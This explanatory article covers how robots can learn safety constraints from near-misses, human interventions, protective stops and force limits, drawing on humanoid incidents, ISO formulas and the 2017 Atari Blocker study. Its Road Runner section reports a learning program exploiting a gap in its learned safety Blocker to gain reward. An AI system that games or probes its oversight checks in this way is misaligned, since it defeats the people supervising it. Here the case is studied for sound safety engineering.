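# Learning robot safety constraints from near-misses and human interventions

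## Why a robot needs examples of danger and how it can get them without accidents

Learning safety constraints from near-misses and human interventions teaches a robot what is dangerous without letting it do harm. A robot that learns by trial and error acts and observes the results. This works for most of a task, where a mistake such as dropping a spoon does little harm. It works badly for learning about danger, because the most instructive outcomes are ones nobody wants to happen even once. The robot can instead learn from records of events that stopped short of harm, such as a person taking the controls, a motion halting automatically, a sensor measuring too much force, or a machine narrowly missing someone's head.

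One such event took place on 7 September 2026 in Shaoxing, in eastern China, where an engineer was testing a humanoid robot made by Unitree. Just after the test began, the robot started to spin and kick. Some of the kicks just missed the engineer's face, as Ζώταλη (2026) reported in *Κίνα* for HuffPost Greece. One kick sent an object flying. Ζώταλη said it was a mobile phone, while Yıldız (2026), in *Çin’de insansı robot geliştiricisine saldırdı*, and RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) said it was the remote control in the engineer's hand. The engineer dodged a further kick and was unhurt. RT, a Russian state broadcaster, gave the date and reported that the developers suspected either a fault in the control system's feedback or a miscalibrated motion sensor.

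The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), a machine-written entry in a public register of AI incidents, reports that a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a martial arts show at a science museum in Xiangyang. She lost four teeth. Nobody has shown that this kick and the one in Shaoxing had similar causes, but if they did, engineers could have learned much the same thing from the Shaoxing kick, where the only loss was a phone or a remote control.

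### How a robot learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot learns by trial and error. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including the angles of the robot's joints, what it is holding, and where the people are. An *action* is a command the robot can issue, such as moving its gripper five centimetres to the left. After each action, a program returns a number, the *reward*, which the designer sets up to be high when the work goes well. The *policy* is the rule, usually a trained network, the robot uses to pick an action from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

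A robot never observes the full state of its environment. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that an image can reveal an object's shape but leave its mass or friction uncertain. For example, moving a full cup safely near electronics requires different motions from moving an empty one. If nothing in the robot's observations distinguishes the two cups, it can't learn to treat them differently, however much experience it has.

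Gao and colleagues also distinguish execution from training. During execution, a new observation can change the robot's next move without changing its policy. An arm that halts when it touches something has therefore reacted but not learned, and it may well make the same move tomorrow unless someone uses the event in training.

To see why danger is a special problem, take an invented example. A robot arm in a home kitchen puts clean cutlery away in a drawer while a person works at the counter beside it. It has two routes to the drawer. The short one takes four seconds and passes close to the person's hands; the long one takes six seconds and is safe. The designer sets the reward at −1 for every second and −1,000 for an injury. The arm's software keeps an estimate of what each route is worth, and after every trip it moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received:

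new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward received − old estimate)

After enough trips without an injury, the estimates settle near −4 for the short route and −6 for the long one, so the arm takes the short route. Suppose that one short trip in 1,000 injures someone. On average, the arm will make 1,000 short trips before it receives the −1,000 penalty for an injury. The designer included that penalty in the program from the start, but it doesn't affect the arm's estimates until someone is hurt.

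When the injury happens, that trip earns −1,004, the estimate for the short route drops from −4 to −104, and the arm switches to the long route. The switch may not last, because learners of this kind occasionally retry rejected actions in case the early evidence was misleading. Each uneventful try raises the estimate by a tenth of its remaining distance from −4. After 38 of them, the estimate is above −6 again and the arm returns to the short route.

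Even an arm with perfect knowledge of its rewards would choose the short route, so more data would not solve the problem. The short route is worth an average of −4 minus one thousandth of 1,000, or −5, which is still better than −6 for the longer route. The arm would save two seconds per trip and injure someone once in every thousand trips, on average. A large enough penalty would reverse the choice, but the designer would have to guess how large. This is one reason to use a *safety constraint*, a limit on states or actions that the robot must respect whatever its task. For example, "no blade within ten centimetres of a hand" rules out the short route for knives, however much time it saves. A person or a learning procedure still has to determine where the limit belongs.

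The arm can learn to avoid an accident it has never had. When training changes a network's output for one state, the output for similar states changes too, unlike in the two-route example, where each situation has its own number. A bad experience with a fork near a sleeve can therefore lower the estimate for a knife near a wrist. A near-miss can serve as the similar experience, but only if someone marks it. Otherwise, a trip on which the blade passes two centimetres from a hand earns −4, the same as a trip on which the person has left the room.

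### Simulation, demonstrations and rules

Real attempts use up equipment, time and people's effort, and Gao and colleagues note that a failure can also leave the robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. Engineers have several established ways to reduce the number of real attempts. Simulation moves the trial and error into software, where accidents do no harm, but the robot meets only the dangers that the simulator's makers built in. Demonstrations let the robot copy a person who does the task well, but a careful demonstrator avoids danger, so the recordings contain few examples of situations close to danger or of how to get out of it. Hand-written rules require no experience, but they cover only the hazards their author thought of.

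*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show how rules can fail. Someone asks a household robot to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot obeys its rule to keep its arm clear of the pitcher, but the cord drags the pitcher off the table.

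CORE, a navigation system, infers rules from camera images and keeps the robot inside the resulting boundaries. In 30 trials on a physical four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or drawing the boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary. Thirty trials of one system are not many, but they suggest that identifying the right limit may be harder than enforcing it. Examples of danger help a robot identify that limit.

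The objection also applies in part to learning. Tsai and colleagues observe that evidence for learned safety depends on the training experience, and they ask what protects the robot from a hazard that nobody encoded or observed. Near-misses and interventions let the robot observe more hazards with tolerable drawbacks, but in a home where no cord ever caught on anything, they would not teach it that cords can catch.

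### Accidents, near-misses and precursor events

An *accident* is an event that hurts a person or damages property. A *near-miss* is an unplanned event that could have caused harm but did not. For decades, safety officers in aviation and other industries have judged whether an event could have caused harm by asking whether a slight shift in time or position would easily have led to injury or damage. The Shaoxing kick meets that test because a shift of one step could easily have led to harm.

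An *intervention* is any act by which a human supervisor overrides the robot, including pressing the emergency stop. In a *block*, the supervisor stops an action before the robot executes it, as a person did for a program learning Atari games in a 2017 experiment. In a *takeover*, the supervisor steers the robot for a while and then hands control back. A *protective stop* is an automatic halt triggered when a sensor reading crosses a set limit. It is not an intervention, because no human decides on it.

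All of these can serve as *precursor events*. A precursor event is any recorded event that the system's builder takes as a sign of possible harm, whether a near-miss, an intervention or an exceeded limit. It is in the log only because somebody decided to record events of its kind, whereas a near-miss can happen without anyone finding out. The two categories therefore overlap only partly, and much of the practical trouble comes from unrecorded near-misses and from precursor events of other kinds.

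If the person in the kitchen takes over because the arm is putting forks in the spoon compartment, the log records an intervention even though nothing was dangerous. The log would omit a near-miss in which the arm carries a paring knife past the back of the person's wrist while the person is looking at the stove, because the person doesn't intervene and no sensor reading crosses a limit.

A system that logged only interventions could also have missed the Shaoxing kick. In Yıldız's account, the robot finished by itself, with a bow in the style of a martial artist. If that is right, the engineer never overrode the robot, and the log would have had no entry for that test. If the flying object was indeed the remote, the engineer had also lost, for some moments, the obvious means of overriding the robot. The laboratory's security cameras did record the kick, which is an argument for keeping video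 as well as a list of button presses.

Sometimes the same event is both a near-miss and an intervention. heise online's *Malfunction* describes a Unitree H1 humanoid that began to flail while hanging from a test frame in a Chinese factory. According to the article, the test engineers switched it off before it could injure anyone. If that account is accurate, the engineers certainly intervened, but that they prevented an injury is an inference, because nobody can observe what the robot would have hit if they had left it on. The outcome is even harder to infer when a supervisor blocks an action, because none of the action is visible.

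Contact without damage is harder to classify. At a university sports event in Xi'an, a dancing humanoid unexpectedly hugged a student. The OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026), another machine-written entry, attributes the hug to signal interference from drones and lists no injuries. It was therefore not an accident, but whether it was a near-miss depends on how hard the robot held the student and how much harder it might have held. In the kitchen, a brush against a person's sleeve is clearly a near-miss if the arm is carrying a knife, but hardly one if it is carrying a spoon. If the arm touches the person's palm while handing over a spoon on request, the contact is planned and so is not a near-miss.

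A single event can also be both an accident and a near-miss. Futurism, citing CNBC, reports on a lawsuit by Robert Gruendel, formerly the principal robotic safety engineer at the humanoid maker Figure AI. Gruendel alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee and punched a refrigerator, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. If the allegation is true, the event was an accident because it damaged the refrigerator, and a near-miss for the employee. A log that allows only one label per event would list this as property damage and omit the near-miss, which matters more, so it is better to record the outcome separately for each person and object involved.

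None of these labels contains the cause. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The event "records an outcome, not its cause", and the position estimate may have been stale, the grasp unsuitable or the motion late. The two explanations the Shaoxing developers offered would also require different repairs. If a sensor was out of calibration, the policy may have been sound, and training it to kick less would not fix the sensor.

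### Five hundred hours in the kitchen

Back to the invented kitchen arm, and to some invented figures for it. A person supervises the arm for 500 hours while it stores cutlery. Nobody is injured. The log looks like this:

| Entry | Count | Average gap | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 900 | 33 minutes | The person takes the controls |
| Protective stop | 240 | 2 hours 5 minutes | A sensor reading crosses the limit at which the arm halts |
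| Exceeded force limit | 60 | 8 hours 20 minutes | The arm presses on something harder than the designer allows |
| Injury | 0 | none | |

This log has 1,200 entries from 500 hours of operation, or one for every 25 minutes. The approach is attractive because it provides this many examples, while a robot that learned only from injuries would have had none from the same period.

One incident can produce several of the 1,200 entries. When a drawer jams, the arm may press too hard, halt automatically and then wait for the person to free it by hand, which adds an entry to each of the top three rows. The log also doesn't show how many of the 900 takeovers were related to danger. A person who takes the controls every half hour may be afraid of the knives, or may just want the forks in the right place. The table has no entry for the paring knife that went past the back of the wrist.

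## Choosing which events to record as signs of danger

The kitchen log has no entry for the paring knife because none of the events its builder had chosen in advance to record happened. There are seven common candidates for such events. A person can block an action, take over, or press the emergency stop. The robot's planner can abort a motion, and its sensors can detect a person who is too close, a contact that is too hard, or an imminent collision. Each signal detects some dangers, misses others, and sometimes occurs when nothing is wrong.

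### Blocks, takeovers and emergency stops

A supervisor can block an action only if the robot displays it and waits. Blocks are useful to record because people notice things no sensor measures, such as a child about to run round the corner of the counter. A danger goes unrecorded if the supervisor overlooks it or has no time to judge it, and a nervous supervisor will block harmless actions too.

A takeover begins when a person grips the arm or moves a joystick. It often marks a situation that the policy handles badly, but it comes late. If the person needs a second to react and the arm moves at 0.5 m/s, the arm travels half a metre between the start of the trouble and the takeover. The logging software therefore has to keep the last several seconds of data in memory and save them with the entry. As in the kitchen log, a record of takeovers omits dangers that the person doesn't notice and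 includes harmless events such as misplaced forks.

Few people press an emergency stop lightly, so every press is worth reviewing. Recording only presses would miss dangers that pass before anyone can react, or that occur when the button is out of reach, as it may have been in Shaoxing. People also create false entries by testing the button, leaning on it or using it to switch the robot off at the end of the day. The logging computer needs its own power supply so that an emergency stop doesn't shut it down and lose the most important seconds of the recording.

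### Motions that the planner aborts

The motion planner, the software that computes a path for the arm, aborts a motion when it finds no path free of collisions or when something new appears on the path. An abort can reveal a hand crossing the route before the arm touches it or a supervisor reacts. But the planner won't abort for a hazard missing from its map, such as the lamp cord in Tsai and colleagues' thought experiment. Aborts also have harmless causes, such as a reflection that the camera registers as an obstacle, a shelf out of reach, or a search that runs out of time.

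*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that brakes as hard as it can whenever it cannot find a command that satisfies all its constraints. Possible causes include a delayed sensor, which is a maintenance problem, and a suddenly obstructed path, where the obstruction may be somebody's hand. The record of each braking event should therefore include the software's error code to help tell these cases apart.

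### Protective stops and the separation distance

A laser scanner or camera can measure the distance to the nearest person and halt the robot when that distance falls below a limit. For industrial robots, the limit is the *protective separation distance*, the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before contact with an approaching person.

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work beside people. Most of its requirements are now in the second part of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, according to the introduction to ISO's *Robotics* (2025). *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts. It locates the distance formulas in Annex L, which is binding, and the limits on contact force and pressure in Annex M, which is formally only guidance, although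 the binding text refers to it. The standard covers workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and where the people near the robot are working adults, so anyone building a household robot has to use these numbers outside the standard's scope.

Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula term by term:

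S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes. S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C is how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s, the formula's fixed walking speed, towards a robot moving at 0.5 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to stop, and the three allowances total 0.10 m.

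- The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m.
- The robot covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m while it reacts.
- It covers ½ × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 m while it brakes, because a steadily slowing robot travels half as far as it would at full speed.
- With the allowances, the distance is 0.64 + 0.05 + 0.075 + 0.10 = 0.865 m.

Almost three quarters of this distance comes from the assumption about how fast the person moves. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives a distance of about 0.35 m, partly because its arm is slower and stops sooner, and partly because it assumes that people move at 0.8 m/s. If people moved at 1.6 m/s, the same arm would need about 0.53 m.

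*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the fixed value for a reaching hand as 2.0 m/s, which would raise the distance in the worked case to 1.025 m. A person working at the counter beside the kitchen arm is always closer than that, so this limit would keep the arm stopped. An arm that shares a counter with a person has to rely mainly on limits on contact.

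With a humanoid, even the stopping time is uncertain, because it depends on the balance software and on where the robot is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore uses the longest measured stopping time and treats the distance calculated from it as a bound rather than a certified value.

A protective stop signals that a person came close enough for the robot to reach them before it could halt. The sensor misses anyone outside its view, and it also triggers stops for things that pose no danger. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that most monitoring systems treat an automated delivery vehicle as a person. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) report in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* that people who were merely walking past also caused stops in the factories they studied.

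### Time to collision

Unlike a distance limit, *time-to-collision* depends on whether the person and the robot are approaching each other. It is the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a person 1.2 m away walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that approaches at 0.5 m/s, they will meet in 1.2 / 2.1 = 0.57 s, and the arm needs 0.4 s of that to stop. If the person stands still and the arm moves forward at 0.1 m/s, the time-to-collision for the same gap is 12 s.

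The robot's software calculates this time from successive camera or radar positions. A low value can reveal a fast approach while the person is still outside the distance limit. Time-to-collision is a poor guide to slow movements at close range. A blade 2 cm from a hand and closing at 1 cm/s has a time-to-collision of 2 s, which looks safer than the walker's 0.57 s. The calculation also assumes that both parties keep their present speed and direction, so it does not account for a sudden turn.

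Measurement noise causes false readings. On a camera that takes 30 frames a second, an error of 2 cm between two frames looks like a movement of 0.6 m/s. Every handover also triggers the signal, because the hand and the gripper are supposed to meet.

Parma and colleagues use a related measure that includes the person's acceleration. It predicts the smallest gap that would occur if the robot braked immediately. They compared it in simulation with a standard rule that assumes the person keeps approaching at a constant speed. In 15,000 seconds, the robot completed 41 laps of its task under the standard rule and 994 under one version of the new one. That version had an advantage because it could also swerve off its path, which the standard controller could not. The result still suggests how often a cautious distance rule can interrupt a robot, and each interruption would be logged.

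### Contact force and pressure

A force sensor in the wrist, or torque sensors in the joints, measure how hard the arm presses. The accepted limits appear in *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) by DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. ISO/TS 15066 adopted them, and Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli confirm in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) that Annex M of the 2025 standard keeps them unchanged. The table shows the limits for clamping, where the robot traps part of the body. A range means that the limit varies within a body region.

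| Body region | Force (N) | Pressure (N/cm²) | Multiplier for a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | none |
| Face | 65 | 110 | none |
| Neck | 150 | 140–210 | 2 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 160–210 | 2 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 2 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 2 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 210 | 2 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 190–220 | 2 |
| Forearms and wrists | 160 | 180–190 | 2 |
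| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 2 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 | 2 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 210–220 | 2 |

The pressure limits come from an experiment that measured the pressure at which 100 volunteers began to feel pain. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three in four volunteers felt pain at or below it. Exceeding a pressure limit is therefore evidence of pain, but not necessarily of injury. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to keep injuries below the lowest grade on a standard scale. DGUV also rules out any contact with the eyes or larynx, whatever the force.

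A contact fails if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit, but the robot's sensors normally measure only force. Pressure is force divided by contact area. If the arm presses the back of a spoon against a palm with 10 N over 2 cm², the pressure is a harmless 5 N/cm². The same force on a knife tip of 1 mm² produces 1,000 N/cm², nearly four times the limit for the palm. According to slides by Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, the force limits are for blunt contacts and the pressure limits are for semi-sharp ones, so even the pressure limits don't really fit a knife.

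A wrist sensor also misses a collision between the arm's elbow and a person. It gives false alarms when a drawer jams or when the arm swings a heavy pan quickly.

Force has the further drawback that nobody can measure it until contact has begun. A builder can get around this by converting the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella and colleagues treat the flesh as a spring between two masses, the robot and the part of the body it hits. The force peaks when both are moving at the same speed. The energy in the spring at that moment must not exceed F²/2k, where F is the force limit and k the stiffness of the flesh. This gives

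highest safe speed = (F / √k) × √(1/m_robot + 1/m_person)

where the masses are those that effectively take part in the collision. Take a robot with an effective mass of 4 kg that bumps a forearm. ISO/TS 15066 assigns the forearm a mass of 2 kg, DGUV's test device imitates it with a spring of 40 N/mm, and the limit for a brief impact is 2 × 160 = 320 N. The highest safe speed is about 1.4 m/s. If the counter pins the forearm so that it can't recoil, the speed drops to 0.8 m/s.

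The whole force curve is worth recording, not only its peak. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) surveyed learning methods for tasks such as polishing, insertion and massage, in which the robot must stay in contact with something. They recommend limiting the force's size, how fast it rises and its total effect over time. Checking the last two limits afterwards requires a log of the whole curve. Zhang, Dai and colleagues also report that detailed data on failures and near-misses in contact are scarce, and that this holds back the safety of general-purpose robot models.

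### Recording the margin

The *margin* is a measurement minus its limit. In the worked case, the limit is 0.865 m. Suppose three people pass the robot at 0.87 m, 0.86 m and 0.30 m. A log that records only crossings of the limit has no entry for the first person and identical entries for the other two. The margins are +0.005 m, −0.005 m and −0.565 m, so a log of margins correctly records the first two passes as nearly the same and the third as much closer.

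Margins can also reveal a problem before any limit is crossed. If worn brakes lengthen the stopping time from 0.3 s to 0.4 s, the required distance grows from 0.865 m to 1.05 m. People who pass at the same distance as before have 18.5 cm less margin. The log will show this only if someone remeasures the stopping time and updates the limit.

Training also benefits from recording how strong a contact was, not only whether it crossed a limit. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated arm to pick small objects from a person's palm, which is hard to do without touching the hand. They set the force limit at 50 N and added a safety term to the reward, equal to 50 minus the measured force. A contact of 10 N therefore adds 40 to the reward, and a contact of 60 N subtracts 10. If the reward had penalised only crossings, it would not have favoured 10 N over 49 N.

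Adding the safety term cut the share of simulated attempts that exceeded the force limit from 52% to 13%. Doubling the term's weight alone made the arm too cautious. The final version combined the doubled weight with terms for smooth movement and small steps near the hand. It exceeded the limit in 0.2% of attempts and completed the task in 87%. A rival method, which treated the force limit as a constraint during training, had the same violation rate but completed the task in only 56% of attempts.

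Mulkana and colleagues then ran 360 handovers with 12 people and a real arm, and every contact stayed below 10 N. A filter capped the gripper's kinetic energy at 0.30 joules throughout, so the result doesn't show that the trained policy is safe by itself. If the spring model is right, the cap alone doesn't guarantee forces below 50 N either. It allows the 0.93 kg gripper to move at 0.8 m/s, and hitting a free half-kilogram hand with a stiffness of 75 N/mm at that speed would produce a peak force of about 125 N. The policy's gentle approach probably did much to keep the forces low, and the participants, who had been told to be careful, may also have helped.

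### Where to put the threshold

Every threshold trades false alarms against missed dangers. In an invented example, reviewers watch video of 1,000 occasions on which the kitchen arm passed near a person and judge that 40 were dangerous. They then work out how many false alarms and missed dangers different limits on the gap between arm and person would have produced.

| Limit | Alarms | Dangers caught | False alarms | Missed dangers |
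|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 30 | 18 | 12 | 22 |
| 10 cm | 90 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| 20 cm | 300 | 37 | 263 | 3 |
| 30 cm | 600 | 38 | 562 | 2 |

Widening the limit from 10 to 20 cm catches seven more dangers but adds 203 false alarms, or 29 for each extra danger caught. Widening it again to 30 cm catches one more danger and adds 299 false alarms. The best limit depends on what an alarm does. A false alarm that halts the arm wastes working time and may tempt people to switch the sensor off, whereas one that only creates a log entry uses some storage and a little of a reviewer's attention. The builder can therefore halt the arm at 10 cm and record everything within 30 cm.

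Recording widely also lets the builder change the threshold later. Bajrami and colleagues installed cameras in two working factory cells and recorded people's movements over several shifts. They then replayed the movements against protective zones of different sizes and counted the stops each zone would have caused. A larger zone causes more stops because more passers-by enter it, but with a smaller one the robot has to move more slowly or brake harder to remain safe. In one cell the best compromise reduced the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells.

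A count of stops would not have been enough for this replay. The replay's weakness is the assumption that people would have walked the same way whatever the zone's size. That is plausible for passers-by but less so for someone working with the robot, who may step back when it speeds up.

### A knife at a legal distance

In the invented table, even the widest limit misses two dangers. Suppose that both times the arm was carrying a knife point-first towards the person, more than 30 cm away. A spoon in the same position would have produced the same distance, time-to-collision and contact force of zero.

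Roberta Nelson Shea, a standards expert at the robot maker Universal Robots, introduced ISO/TS 15066 at a conference in 2016. She asked there whether a robot with limited force is still acceptable when its job is to handle a knife, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*. ISO makes a similar point by contrasting a hot metal bolt, which is a small but harmful load, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless.

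The separation distance is also based on the assumption that the danger ends when the robot stops. This is false for a knife that slips out of the gripper, hot soup that slops forward when the arm brakes, and an object already in flight, as in Shaoxing.

A builder who thinks of knives can add a rule for them, such as keeping a larger distance whenever the blade points at someone, but this doesn't cover objects nobody thought of. Interventions help because a person can object to a knife, a pan or a caught cord even if nobody has written a rule for it. Builders can also save some moments at random when no signal has gone off and have people review them. Without such a sample, nobody can estimate how many dangers the log misses.

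### What each entry should contain

Gao and colleagues argue that robots need usable records of what they observed, what they were commanded to do and what happened as a result. For precursor events, seven fields cover most of this. The example is an invented takeover in the kitchen.

| Field | What to store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The moment of the trigger, with recordings from before and after it | 14:32:07, from 10 s before to 5 s after |
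| State | Joint positions and speeds, people's positions, the object held, video | Paring knife, point forward; person at the stove |
| Proposed action | The command that the policy chose | Move 5 cm left |
| Executed action | The movement that the robot actually made | Person pulled the arm 12 cm to the right |
| Trigger | Every signal that went off, with its error code | Takeover |
| Margin | The measurement and the limit in force, not just the difference | Gap 0.31 m, recording limit 0.30 m |
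| Stated reason | The supervisor's own words | "The knife was pointing at my wrist" |

The log needs separate fields for the proposed and executed actions because the two differ when a person or a safety filter intervenes. When a person blocks an action, the robot executes nothing. With a filter like ContactRL's, it executes a slower version of the command. If the log contained only the executed action, training would credit the policy with caution that came from the person or the filter.

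Entries from one incident, like those from the jammed drawer, also need a shared incident number so that the builder doesn't count them as separate dangers.

The stated reason is the only field that depends on someone's memory, so the supervisor should give it within seconds, by speaking or tapping a choice on a screen. The choices should include "not about danger" and "don't know", so that a person who took over because of misplaced forks doesn't have to pick a danger that wasn't there.

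## Letting a human block dangerous actions while the robot learns

A block stops a dangerous action before the robot moves, whereas a human takeover or protective stop comes after it has started moving. A supervisor who blocked every dangerous action could in principle let a robot learn by trial and error without an accident. But the supervisor would have to check every action, and a learning robot may take millions. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) reduced this work by having a person block dangerous actions for a few hours, then training a classifier on that person's decisions to take over permanently. They tested the method on video games rather than robots, and estimated how much human labour it would need in other settings.

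### The 2017 procedure

At first, a person stands between the learning program and the game:

1. The program observes the state and proposes an action.
2. The person looks at both. If the action is acceptable, the game executes it and the program receives the usual reward.
3. If the action is catastrophic, the person sends a safe action to the game instead, and the program receives a penalty in place of the reward.
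4. The software stores the state, the proposed action and a label that records whether the person blocked it.

Saunders and colleagues then use the stored decisions to train the *Blocker*, a classifier that imitates the person's choices of which actions to block. The person keeps checking actions until the Blocker performs well on labelled examples held back from its training. The Blocker then takes over from the person and checks every action.

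They define a catastrophic action as one that the supervisor finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A learner driver, for example, may go too slowly but must not hit a pedestrian. In the kitchen, a supervisor following this rule would let the arm put forks in the spoon compartment and would block it only when it moved a knife toward a wrist. The resulting labels would be much cleaner than those from the 900 takeovers in the kitchen log, which mix ordinary mistakes with catastrophic actions.

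The Blocker scores each action between 0 and 1 and blocks any action whose score exceeds a threshold. Saunders and colleagues wanted it to miss no dangerous actions and were willing to accept false alarms. They start with a very low threshold, at which the Blocker stops many harmless actions, and raise it only until the program can learn the game.

The Blocker must also replace each action it blocks. In Pong, it always moved the paddle up. In Space Invaders, it kept the program's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the program had to choose again until the Blocker accepted its action, and the action with the lowest danger score was always allowed. The obvious substitute for a robot arm is to stand still, but this can be unsafe if the arm is holding a hot pan over someone's hand.

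### Results in three Atari games

Nothing in an Atari game is really harmful, so Saunders and colleagues treated one outcome in each game as a catastrophe. Two of them supervised the agent for 4.5 hours with the game slowed down. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | None |
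| Space Invaders | The program shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The program loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Programs that nobody supervised caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, so the two zeros are not luck. Blocking did not seem to slow the learning. In Road Runner, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000. That is a large improvement but still far from safe. A robot arm that carried out ten commands a second and caused harm once in 10,000 commands would cause harm about every 17 minutes.

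The Pong Blocker also worked on programs it had not been trained with. It stopped every catastrophe they attempted, even when a program had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. If this held for robots, a maker could change the policy without collecting the labels again. Pong is an easy case, though, because the danger depends only on where the paddle is.

### Why penalties without blocking failed

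A simpler scheme would keep the penalty but not block any actions. Saunders and colleagues trained programs this way for comparison. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the highest total reward the program could earn, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. In Space Invaders, the penalty could not be that large because the learning algorithm cut all rewards to +1 or −1. The penalty-only programs caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised ones, but the rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games.

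In Pong the cause was *catastrophic forgetting*, in which later training overwrites something a network has already learned. Once the program avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains few examples of the zone. Each update adjusts the network to suit other situations and, as a side effect, changes what it would do near the zone. The kitchen arm in the earlier example returned to the short route because uneventful trips raised its estimate, but a network can drift back towards danger without making any such trips. Even after the program had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

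Another possible explanation is that the program entered the zone by chance, since it picks its actions partly at random. To tell the two explanations apart, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a program with a Blocker attempted a catastrophe in Pong, with learning and randomness each switched on or off.

| Attempted catastrophes per game | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random choice | 0.012 | 0.003 |
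| Always the top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Switching off the learning helped, but removing the randomness while the program was still learning did not, which suggests that forgetting was the main cause. A robot that is supposed to keep improving has to keep learning, so it needs the Blocker permanently.

### How training found a gap in the Blocker

In the game Road Runner, a program can earn more points by dying at the right moment on Level 1 and repeating part of it than by moving on to Level 2. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the program began to run along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to prevent these deaths because the corner looked different from the rest of the screen. The death rate rose almost to that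 of an unsupervised program.

The program did this without planning, by trying many variations at random. The Blocker stopped the ones it recognised as dangerous, and training reinforced any that got through and earned points. Whenever the reward favours a dangerous action, training is also a search for the Blocker's mistakes, and the search becomes more thorough the longer training runs. The kitchen arm, for example, saves two seconds by passing close to a person's hands. If its Blocker recognised a knife only from the side, training could favour trips on which the knife points straight at the camera.

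Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then trained it again. The average death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, which is a strong argument for reviewing labels before training. But the problem became apparent only after a long series of deaths, which on a real robot would have been accidents.

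### The cost in human hours

Saunders and colleagues give a formula for how long the person has to watch:

hours of oversight = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the program attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of catastrophes. The person therefore spent 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

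The figure of 166 is low because an untrained program enters the zone very often. After 200,000 frames the program had mostly learned to avoid it, and attempts fell to as few as one in 100,000 observations. If the person had started with a program that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 333 eight-hour working days. The better a robot behaves at the start, the longer a person must watch to collect each example of danger. This is a problem for robot makers, who have good reason to start from a policy that is already fairly safe.

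Blocking can also change the program's behaviour so that the supervisor sees too few examples of other dangerous actions. In Space Invaders, once the person had blocked the program from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for examples from those barriers would have taken 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some games with the program in the centre or on the right. They estimated that Montezuma's Revenge would take a year or more of labour, because a program might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a dangerous ledge.

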